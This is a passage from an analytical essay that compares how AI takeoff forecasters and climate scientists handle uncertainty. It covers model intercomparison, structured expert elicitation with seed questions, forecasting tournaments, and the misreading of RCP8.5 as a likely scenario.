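Other quantities cannot be measured until more capable AI exists. These include the returns to research when AI does all of it, how much further research taste can improve once AI surpasses the best human researchers on every kind of problem, and how much a workforce of millions of such systems could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Kwa says that even the simple model probably can't be tested on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

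Nobody has measured the effects of doubled carbon dioxide on the modern climate, but the air already holds about one and a half times as much carbon dioxide as before industrialisation, which gives about 60 per cent of the forcing from a doubling. Most AI speed-ups measured so far are around twofold, whereas a fast takeoff would require speed-ups many times larger.

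## Agreement between models

When measurements leave a quantity uncertain, modellers can check whether other models produce the same estimate. Climate scientists have organised such comparisons since 1989. AI forecasters have far fewer models to compare, and several of those are closely related.

### How climate modellers run the same experiment

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) designs experiments that groups around the world run on their own climate models. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, expect more than 30 modelling centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data to the seventh round, CMIP7. Modellers were still submitting their first CMIP7 results in November (EERIE, *All things CMIP7*, 2026), so the latest completed round is CMIP6.

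Every group has to run a small set of compulsory experiments, which Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, describe as the "entry card". They include:

- a control run in which conditions stay as they were in 1850
- a historical run from 1850 to 2021
- a run in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year
- a run in which carbon dioxide quadruples at once, from which modellers estimate climate sensitivity
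- three runs of the atmosphere alone, with fixed sea temperatures, to measure each model's forcing

CMIP gives every modelling group the same input data on greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. If two models then simulate different amounts of warming, the cause must be differences between the models or chance variation in their simulated weather. The groups also put their results in a public archive, using the same names and file formats, so a scientist who has never run a climate model can compare dozens of them.

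### What agreement is worth

Climate scientists sometimes call giving every model equal weight "model democracy". Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, applies Condorcet's jury theorem on majority voting to this practice. Suppose 11 models are used to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether summers in some region will become drier. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. With 101 models, the figure is about 98 per cent. But if each model has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 11 is right just 25 per cent of the time, and adding models lowers that chance further.

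Climate models' errors are not independent. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) note in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that modelling groups share literature, formulas for small-scale processes, evaluation data and sections of code. *Climate model genealogy*, an analysis of the fifth CMIP round, found that most models were also strongly tied to their predecessors. Researchers traced the code of 167 models and sorted the models into 12 main families.

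A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n models are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of 40 models have a correlation of only 0.06, the models are equivalent to about 12 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind would not raise that number above 17. According to Parker, studies of the models' errors suggest that the actual number may be about 12.

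In 2011 Parker examined several arguments for trusting a result because climate models agree on it, and concluded that none worked for the models of the time. The arguments assume that the models are reliable on the question at hand, which is often hard to justify. If every model represents the same process badly, they can all be wrong in the same direction.

Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that when agreement between models is unreliable, the problem lies in the question asked rather than in the models. In his view, agreement is a reliable sign only when the possible answers exclude one another, as "wetter" and "drier" do, and not when they overlap, as "at least 2 °C" and "at least 3 °C" do. Parker reports that Dethier also thinks it reasonable to presume models reliable on yes-or-no questions unless there is evidence against it, because they contain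 accepted physics and scientists test them heavily.

In more recent work, Parker finds a use for agreement that doesn't require this presumption. Six independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be unanimous on about 53 per cent of yes-or-no questions, compared with only 3 per cent for six that are guessing. Frequent unanimity is therefore evidence that the models are not guessing. However, six models that are each wrong 90 per cent of the time would agree just as often, so scientists need another reason, such as physical theory, to rule that out.

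### The climate models that warmed too much

CMIP6 showed that giving every climate model equal weight can fail. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that 18 per cent of the models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27 per cent were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, warned against saying that CMIP6 as a whole "runs hot", because only some of the models did.

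The hot models matched past climate well across a wide range of measures, and did so better than the previous generation. Scientists became suspicious of them because of evidence from outside the models. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined observations, evidence from ancient climates and studies of individual processes, and estimated that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2.2 and 4.9 °C.

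Researchers then designed tests specifically of how well models simulate the response of global temperature to greenhouse gases. One test compared simulated with observed warming from 1981 to 2017. Greenhouse gases rose a lot in those years, while aerosols and other influences that can hide a model's excessive sensitivity changed much less. Many of the hot models warmed too fast over that period. The hot models that researchers tested on the last ice age, such as CESM2, also simulated it poorly.

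For its 2021 assessment, the IPCC used three studies that weighted climate models by how well they matched observed warming. It averaged the studies' ranges, then averaged the result with that of a simple climate model tuned to the assessed climate sensitivity. The resulting projections of warming by 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of CMIP6 models, depending on the emissions scenario. The IPCC also published the data and instructions needed to repeat the calculation.

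The IPCC long weighted models equally, partly because scientists struggled to show which models were best for a given prediction. Parker adds the political reason that equal weights let the IPCC avoid singling out any country's leading model as inferior. The IPCC still weights models equally for most other quantities, including rainfall, because it has no similarly robust way to set unequal weights.

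The hot models are still useful. There is some chance that climate sensitivity is above 5 °C, and people planning for the worst cases need simulations of such a world. Scientists can also compare models at 2 °C of warming, regardless of when each model reaches it. A hot model reaches it too early, but its rainfall pattern at that temperature may be as accurate as any other model's.

### Two related AI models, and a more distant one

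AI forecasters have nothing like CMIP, but METR's February 2026 timeline model allows one comparison. METR based it on the AI Futures Model but cut the number of parameters from 33 to 8, partly because changing just one parameter in the larger model could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes. The table also includes Epoch AI's GATE, though its milestone is much broader.

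| | AI Futures Model (December 2025) | METR's simpler model | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Automated Coder, then later stages | 99% of AI research automated | All tasks in the economy automated |
| Basis for the ability required | Time horizon | Guess that AI had automated 25 to 50% of AI research tasks by January 2026 | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Growth in computing power | Entered by the modeller | Entered by the modeller | Chosen by an imaginary planner |
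| Can AI automate everything? | Yes | No, it only gets closer | Yes |
| Median date | Late 2030, with Lifland's settings | Late 2032 | No forecast, only results for chosen settings |

METR's date is easy to approximate by hand. In the simpler model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the wait is:

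years = s × (ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) − ln(f ÷ (1 − f))) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here s measures how slowly gains in effective compute turn into automation. METR puts it between 1.5 and 4.2, with a midpoint of 2.85. If f starts at 0.375, the difference between the two logarithms in the brackets is 5.1. METR assumes that computing power initially grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The wait is then 5.7 years from January 2026, until the autumn of 2031. The full simulations, in which growth in computing power slows after 2029 and AI helps with research, give a median about a year later.

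Unlike the AI Futures Model, the simpler model leaves out research taste and any acceleration in time horizons, and it assumes that AI never automates the last few tasks. Both models still forecast very extensive automation in the early 2030s, which suggests that the larger model's forecast did not depend on those features. Climate scientists draw a similar conclusion when a new generation of models removes some old simplifications and still projects about the same warming as the last.

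Agreement between METR's model and the AI Futures Model can't test the assumptions they share. Both use the same kind of equation for software progress, and METR chose its path for computing power after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's. METR took its parameters from other timeline models and from "asking around". It suspects that any reasonable timeline model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. METR bases this opinion on variations of one model, so it is weaker support than a similar result from models that different groups built independently.

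### Three methods and one forecaster

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This agreement made him somewhat more confident.

The three methods measure different things and could have disagreed by many years, so their agreement has some value as evidence. But all three set the same number in the same model, the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The rest of the model then turns that number into a date, using the same forecasts of chips, staff and algorithmic progress each time. If those forecasts are too high, all three dates will be too early.

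The models' data also overlap. The group estimated the growth of uplift largely from surveys of Anthropic's engineers, and it considered Anthropic's sales when choosing a growth rate for revenue. If a company's AI becomes much better at coding, its uplift and revenue will probably rise together. The group also used the Epoch Capabilities Index to relate revenue to ability and to adjust the growth rate of uplift.

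Each method also depends on a guess about which level corresponds to an Automated Coder. The next table shows how far a different guess would move the date, assuming steady growth at rates close to Kokotajlo's.

| Method | Change in the guess | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, doubling every 4 months | From one year to three | 6 months |
| Coding uplift, with the excess over 1 doubling every 5 months | From 20 to 32 | 3.5 months |
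| Revenue, growing sixfold a year | Three times as much revenue | 7 months |

Kokotajlo had used a time horizon of three years until that spring, and the full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32 in its median case. Equally defensible guesses could therefore have put the three dates several months apart. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift values.

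If the errors of the three methods had a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible figure, the methods would provide only as much evidence as 1.15 independent ones. Their errors may well be shared, since all of the group's model-based forecasts had implied that the speed-up the group inferred in November was very unlikely.

Forecasts have sometimes depended more on the forecaster than on the method. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI were four years apart, although both used the same model and had seen the same evidence.

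### Where a date of 2040 comes from

Ege Erdil, who helped build GATE, expects a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

If we treat such an explosion as full automation, Erdil's two numbers imply a 30 per cent chance that full automation arrives between 2029 and 2040. If no explosion has happened by 2029, the chance of full automation by 2040 would be 30 out of the remaining 80, or 38 per cent. Much of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project, whose members now expect AI to replace the best human researchers during 2027, is therefore about whether the feedback loop will cause an explosion soon. Erdil has previously argued that a shortage of chips for experiments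 would hold the loop back.

That argument does not explain the gap between Erdil and METR. The simpler model has no research taste and no runaway growth in ability, and its date barely moves when METR changes how much labour counts relative to computing power. To get 2040 from the formula above, with the other values unchanged, either of these would have to be true:

- **Slower growth.** Effective compute grows a little under threefold a year instead of 13-fold. Since METR has computing power alone growing 2.6-fold, improvement in software would almost have to stop.
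- **Slower automation.** Going from half of all AI research tasks to 73 per cent takes about 1,100 times as much effective compute. METR's middle value implies 17 times.

The second assumption seems more likely to account for the gap, perhaps together with a smaller slowdown in growth. It is also harder to check, because nobody has a good measure of what share of AI research is already automated. Part of the gap may also come from the milestone, since "full automation" is a stricter standard than automating 99 per cent of AI research, particularly if it includes jobs in the rest of the economy.

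### What a common experiment for AI models would specify

Forecasters could settle such questions faster if they ran their models under the same conditions. A set of experiments modelled on CMIP's might include:

- **A shared milestone.** Every group would report when AI can do 99 per cent of AI research tasks, with the same list of tasks.
- **Shared inputs.** Every model would use one path for chips and research staff, so that differences in the dates would come from the equations and the remaining parameters.
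- **A control run.** AI would give no help with research, which would show how much of each forecast depends on feedback.
- **A sudden change.** Research labour would rise tenfold overnight while the number of chips stayed fixed, as carbon dioxide quadruples in the climate experiment. METR's and Greenblatt's assumptions would already give different answers.
- **A hindcast.** Every group would run its model forward from the same past date.
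- **Common outputs.** Groups would publish their code and yearly figures for effective compute, coding uplift and research speed in the same units.

The AI Futures Project, METR and Epoch AI do not appear to have compared their models in the way climate modelers do. METR has listed the differences between its model and the AI Futures Model, which is a start. This work would be easy to extend, since METR says its simpler model took only about 15 hours to build and write up.

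A young field can organise such a comparison quickly. In late 2024, two researchers proposed one for climate and weather models that learn from data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight of these models from six groups. The groups could train their models only on data from 1979 to 2014, which left the next ten years for testing. The organisers also banned carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises so steadily that a model could use it to tell the date and memorise when past events happened. An AI timeline model has a similar problem if it is fitted to years in which chips, spending and test scores all rose together.

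The eight models simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming trend. When the organisers raised sea temperatures by 2 and 4 °C, beyond anything in the training data, the models' predictions diverged. AI takeoff models must also predict far outside their data, so a common experiment would be most informative if it included conditions that no AI company has yet experienced, such as the tenfold increase in labour.

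## Expert judgment where models fall short

Comparing models can't fill a gap that all of them share. Climate scientists face such a gap with the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, and they have filled it partly through structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting, testing and combining specialists' probability estimates. AI forecasters depend on judgment much more heavily, but they often take a model's values from one or two people and seldom test those people first.

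### What ice-sheet models leave out

Ice sheets flow slowly towards the sea under their own weight. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock that lies below sea level and slopes downward inland, so once the edge begins to retreat, the retreat may sustain itself. Tall cliffs exposed by the retreat might also collapse. How fast the ice retreats depends on conditions that are hard to observe, such as how slippery the rock is beneath kilometres of ice. Most CMIP6 climate models kept the ice sheets' shape fixed, and glaciologists simulate ice sheets with separate models.

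*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports the views of 22 specialists on why West Antarctica had recently been losing ice faster. Seven thought the cause was largely natural variability, seven put more weight on outside influences such as warming, and eight weighted the two equally. The satellite record of the ice sheets covered only about 25 years, which was too short to settle the question.

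### Cooke's method, step by step

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known elicitation method in the 1980s. Each expert gives three numbers for every uncertain quantity: a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If an expert judges their own uncertainty accurately, 5 per cent of the true values should fall below their lowest number, 45 per cent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 per cent above their highest.

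To check this, the organisers include seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts do not. For an ice-sheet study in 2012, one seed question asked how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in a particular year. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out how the organisers score the answers. They first calculate:

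D = 2 × M × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and p is the share expected in each (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a D at least this large if the expert's percentiles were sound. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means the expert's ranges are almost certainly wrong.

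Experts could protect their calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards informative answers:

information = Σ p × ln(p ÷ r)

Here r is the share of the whole scale that each interval covers. Narrower ranges get higher information scores. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

In this invented example, two experts answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert's ranges are all the same width.

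| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| D | 0.89 | 6.2 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Typical percentiles | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

B's answers are twice as informative as A's, but four of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges, when only one should have. Suppose the real question is how much an ice sheet will add to sea level. A's 95th percentile and B's median are both 100 centimetres, so A gives a 5 per cent chance of more than that and B gives 50 per cent. The weighted combination puts the chance at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50, or 14 per cent, while equal weights would put it at 27.5 per cent. If B had missed six seed questions instead of four, with three true answers above B's ranges and three below, B's calibration score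 would have been 0.002, and most studies would have excluded B's answer.

Small differences in calibration scores mean little. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, an expert's score drops from 0.83 to 0.39 because four of the medians are exactly right, which happens to put more of the answers in one interval. But large differences are common. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73 per cent scored below 0.05, the level below which a statistician would usually reject an expert's ranges.

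Weighting experts by performance seems to help. In 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, the performance-weighted combination was clearly better calibrated than an equally weighted one in 51 per cent of cases and clearly worse in 8 per cent. That comparison favours performance weighting, because it tests the weights on the same questions used to set them. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, cite a fairer test on 62 studies, in which researchers set the weights with some seed questions and scored them on the rest. Performance weighting still did better. Even this test shows only that skill carries over from one seed question to another. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, point out that people turn to experts when other data don't exist, which makes the answers that matter hard to check.

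### The 2019 ice-sheet study

Bamber and colleagues held two-day workshops in 2018, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine. The experts discussed the questions together but answered alone. They estimated snowfall, melt runoff and the flow of ice into the sea for the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets, under two levels of warming and at four dates, for a total of 72 quantities. They also answered 16 seed questions.

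The experts' calibration scores varied by seven orders of magnitude. Eight experts passed the cut-off of 0.01, six from the American workshop and two from the European one, and only their answers received weight. The table shows the resulting sea-level rise by 2100, measured from 2000. The totals also include other projections for expanding seawater, glaciers and water stored on land.

| Centimetres by 2100 | Warming of 2 °C | Warming of 5 °C |
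|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, median | 26 | 51 |
| Ice sheets, 5th to 95th percentile | 3 to 81 | 7 to 178 |
| Total rise, median | 69 | 111 |
| Total rise, 5th to 95th percentile | 36 to 126 | 62 to 238 |

The upper ends of the ranges are far from the medians partly because the experts thought extremes might occur together. Each expert was asked, for example, how likely runoff in Greenland was to exceed its 95th percentile if ice flow exceeded its own. Accounting for these links made a very large rise in sea level look more likely and raised the estimates by roughly 15 per cent.

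In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC kept this evidence apart from its main projections, which included only processes in which it had at least medium confidence. For very high emissions, the main projections gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. A second version, labelled low confidence, drew on the expert study and a model of collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs, and raised the top of the range to 160 centimetres. The IPCC's summary for policymakers shows this version as a separate dashed line, so a port authority planning for the worst can use the higher figure without mistaking it for the main projection. The two sources are not fully independent, because Rob DeConto, who co-developed the ice-cliff model, was one of the 22 experts in the study.

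### Objections to the ice-sheet estimates

One objection to performance weighting is that a few experts can determine the answer. If Bamber and colleagues had chosen the cut-off that gave the best score, only two of the 22 experts would have received any weight. In a follow-up to the 2012 study, weighting all nine experts equally gave a 95th percentile of 112 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, for 3 °C of warming. Performance weighting, which gave weight to only two experts, reduced that figure to 72 centimetres.

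Experts also misread questions. The 2019 study discarded answers from two people who had misunderstood definitions or starting values. Four others had counted all the ice that would flow into the sea, including ice already displacing seawater, which doesn't raise sea level. One of the four had a high weight, so the study used a model to correct that expert's figures afterwards.

A more basic doubt is whether experts can judge processes that nobody has seen. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* accepts that calibrated experts can provide useful information, but warns that the conditions for this are hard to meet when the phenomenon is new and poorly understood. Physicists were overconfident even about their measurements of the speed of light. The article also cites an argument that expert knowledge of sea level fits too many probability distributions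 to justify choosing one. That argument is close to Katzav's view that climate models identify possibilities.

The seed questions can't remove that doubt, because they mostly test knowledge of ice that glaciologists can already measure. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. Seed questions about single quantities may therefore do little to identify which experts are right about whether extremes will coincide. The elicited range is still useful as a record of what specialists could not rule out in 2018. It was wider than the 2012 range because research in the meantime had revealed new ways for ice to disappear.

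### One forecaster's settings

AI takeoff models contain many more such quantities. In the AI Futures Model, Lifland and Kokotajlo each enter their own values, run the simulations and then adjust the results. Lifland's adjusted forecast for the Automated Coder in December 2025 was a 10 per cent chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. Kokotajlo said he had "just eyeballed" his final distribution for takeoff speed. The table compares their procedure with that of the ice-sheet study.

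| | Ice-sheet study (2019) | AI Futures Model (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose estimates set a result | Eight experts, weighted | One forecaster at a time |
| Test of the estimators | 16 seed questions | No seed questions for the parameters |
| Links between uncertain quantities | Estimated by each expert | Correlations chosen by the modellers |
| Reasons | Collected by questionnaire and summarised | Explained in detail under the forecaster's name |

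The AI forecasters do better on the last row, since outsiders can dispute a named person's reasoning more easily than a pooled distribution. But a single person's guess can move a date a long way. For example, Kokotajlo's lower guess for the time horizon an Automated Coder would need made his forecast about six months earlier. A formal panel would have recorded several people's ranges for that number and checked how often their earlier ranges had contained the true value.

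Polling more experts without preparing them doesn't solve the problem. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. Machines that could do every task better could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

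### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of expert forecasts about AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy.

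The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
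| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't show that expertise helped, because the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with 0.32 million for the superforecasters. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

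Individually, neither kind of forecaster beat a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

The institute also compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

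In Cooke's terms, the resolved questions were seed questions and the risks by 2100 were the targets. Weighting participants by their scores would probably have changed the combined risk estimates very little. Short-run skill may still be relevant, because the participants' accuracy varied too little for a strong relationship to show up easily, and many of the 38 questions were about energy or weapons instead of AI.

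### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. Repeating the surveys lets the institute see who changes their mind and, eventually, who was right.

The experts have again underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

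By the spring of 2026 the panel had modestly revised its views. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts gave a 50 per cent chance of the time horizon reaching eight hours by 2030. Even if it doubles every seven months, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in less than a year.

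The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, more than 20 years after the AI Futures Project's, but it assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, which implies roughly a 40 per cent chance that it happens by 2050. Much of the gap between the two forecasts is still real disagreement, and the panel's short-run errors suggest that its dates are too late.

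The wording of one question also led to a reporting error. The question asked what share of panelists would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. A respondent could expect a fifth of the panel to call progress rapid and still see almost no chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report after titotal and others explained the error.

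### Formal elicitation in AI risk models

Some researchers have begun to use formal expert elicitation to estimate the harm AI might do, most often in cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) has experts estimate risk from AI test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a risk into parameters, such as an attacker's chance of success at one step, and has experts estimate how each would change with AI of different abilities.

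The second study uses the IDEA protocol, in which experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then state how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Asking in this order reduces overconfidence. The same group estimates every parameter because the answers depend on one another. But the protocol doesn't identify which experts are well calibrated. Cooke's method, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions, appears to be rare or absent in AI research so far.

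Finding suitable experts is another difficulty. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and that elicitation is expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models instead of a human panel, which would cost less and let researchers ask hundreds of seed questions. However, the answers may be in the model's training data, and simulated experts based on the same model are likely to share its errors.

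### Seed questions for AI that does not exist yet

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the target questions. The best are predictions in the same field that will resolve shortly after the elicitation, and questions about the past or a neighbouring field are second best. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a full-day workshop, in the same format as the target questions, and warn against turning them into a memory test.

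AI is unusually well supplied with near-term predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* asks about test scores, company revenue, uplift and public opinion, all within a year. An ice-sheet specialist might wait decades for comparable feedback. Some questions could come closer to the parameters of takeoff models:

| What the model needs | Possible seed question | What would remain untested |
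|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | The result of a company's next trial, before anyone sees it | Uplift when AI does all the coding |
| Growth of research taste | The next leading model's score on *TasteVal* | Taste beyond the best human's, on the largest experiments |
| How far labour can replace chips | How much a team slowed when it lost half its chips, from unpublished company records | A hundredfold increase in labour with the same chips |

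The third question would need a company's cooperation, and its own staff could not answer if they already knew the result.

The last column gives the main objection to this approach. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares the approach to trusting someone who forecasts elections well and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Takeoff is closer to the seed questions than alien landings are to elections, because coding uplift and research taste are parts of the takeoff process. Still, a forecaster could understand both perfectly in 2026 and be wrong about what happens when people no longer take part in that process.

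Seed questions are therefore better at disqualifying forecasters than at certifying them. If only half the answers about next year's AI fall within a forecaster's 90 per cent ranges, we have reason to distrust their equally narrow ranges about takeoff. Passing the test shows only that a forecaster knows how uncertain the near future is. A panel could use the test to widen or discard overconfident estimates, then report what the remaining experts cannot rule out, as the IPCC did with the ice sheets.

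The next large test of whether accuracy on shorter forecasts carries over to longer ones will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, these results will come too late to help anyone decide which forecasters to believe.

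## Scenarios read as predictions

An expert panel can report a careful range, but many people first encounter a forecast as a single future with a name or date. Climate scientists designed the RCP8.5 pathway as an extreme, but many researchers later described it as the expected outcome. Readers of *AI 2027* made a similar mistake within a year.

### How an extreme became "business as usual"

After the IPCC's 2007 assessment, climate modellers needed new emissions scenarios by 2010 to finish their runs before the next assessment in 2013. Nobody could write full accounts of future population, economies and technology that quickly. Researchers therefore gave the modellers four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, each named after its radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. They planned to add the social and economic storylines soon afterwards, but did not publish them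 until 2017.

*The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that the forcing in RCP8.5 was higher than in about 90% of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature. Its designers did not assign it a likelihood. But the other three RCPs all assumed some climate policy, so researchers who wanted a no-policy scenario had only RCP8.5.

The designers of the four pathways had warned against using RCP8.5 as a no-policy baseline for the others. The pathways made different assumptions about population and technology, so the difference between RCP8.5 and a lower pathway was not the effect of climate policy alone. However, the paper that described RCP8.5 in detail called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Its lead author, Keywan Riahi, meant that RCP8.5 was at the high end of the possible no-policy futures, and later wished he had been clearer. Hundreds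 of papers kept "business as usual" and dropped "high-emission". For example, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of climate policy in South Korea, describes RCP8.5 as the result if current emissions continue, and compares it with RCP4.5 to estimate what policy would achieve.

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (January 2020), Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. The worst case, RCP8.5, required coal use to increase several-fold by 2100, but coal use had stopped growing and clean energy had become much cheaper.

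Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway that August in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that its total emissions were within 1 per cent of the historical total, and that it was the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. Totals matter because warming depends mainly on cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, but they respond slowly when yearly emissions change. Yearly emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. The defence was therefore reasonable for planning to 2050, but it gave little support to the pathway's emissions in 2100, when the pathways differ most.

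### What a high-end scenario is for

An unlikely scenario can still be useful in an experiment. Suppose a region's rainfall varies by about 10 per cent from year to year and rises by 3 per cent for each degree of warming. The difference between two 30-year averages would have a chance error of about 2.6 per cent. The effect of one degree of warming would be only slightly larger than that error, but the effect of 4.5 degrees would be about five times as large as the error. Modellers also need strong warming to look for tipping points, as Gavin Schmidt explains on RealClimate. Neither use depends on the economic assumptions behind the emissions.

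High forcing could also result from lower emissions than RCP8.5 assumed. When researchers ran climate models with RCP8.5's emissions and let the models calculate how much carbon dioxide stayed in the air, the concentration averaged 44 parts per million higher than in the official pathway.

The CMIP7 scenarios still include a high-emissions case, but it is lower than before. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, are implausible. They name their seven scenarios after the path emissions take and no longer include worlds with no climate policy at all. The table compares three of the seven with SSP5-8.5, using results from a simple climate model that Hausfather (2026) ran for all of them in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

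| Scenario | Assumption | CO₂ emitted, 2024 to 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | No climate policy, very high fossil fuel use | 7,600 | 4.7 |
| High | Governments roll back existing policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6 to 4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5 °C by as little as plausible, then returns towards it | 310 | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.5) |

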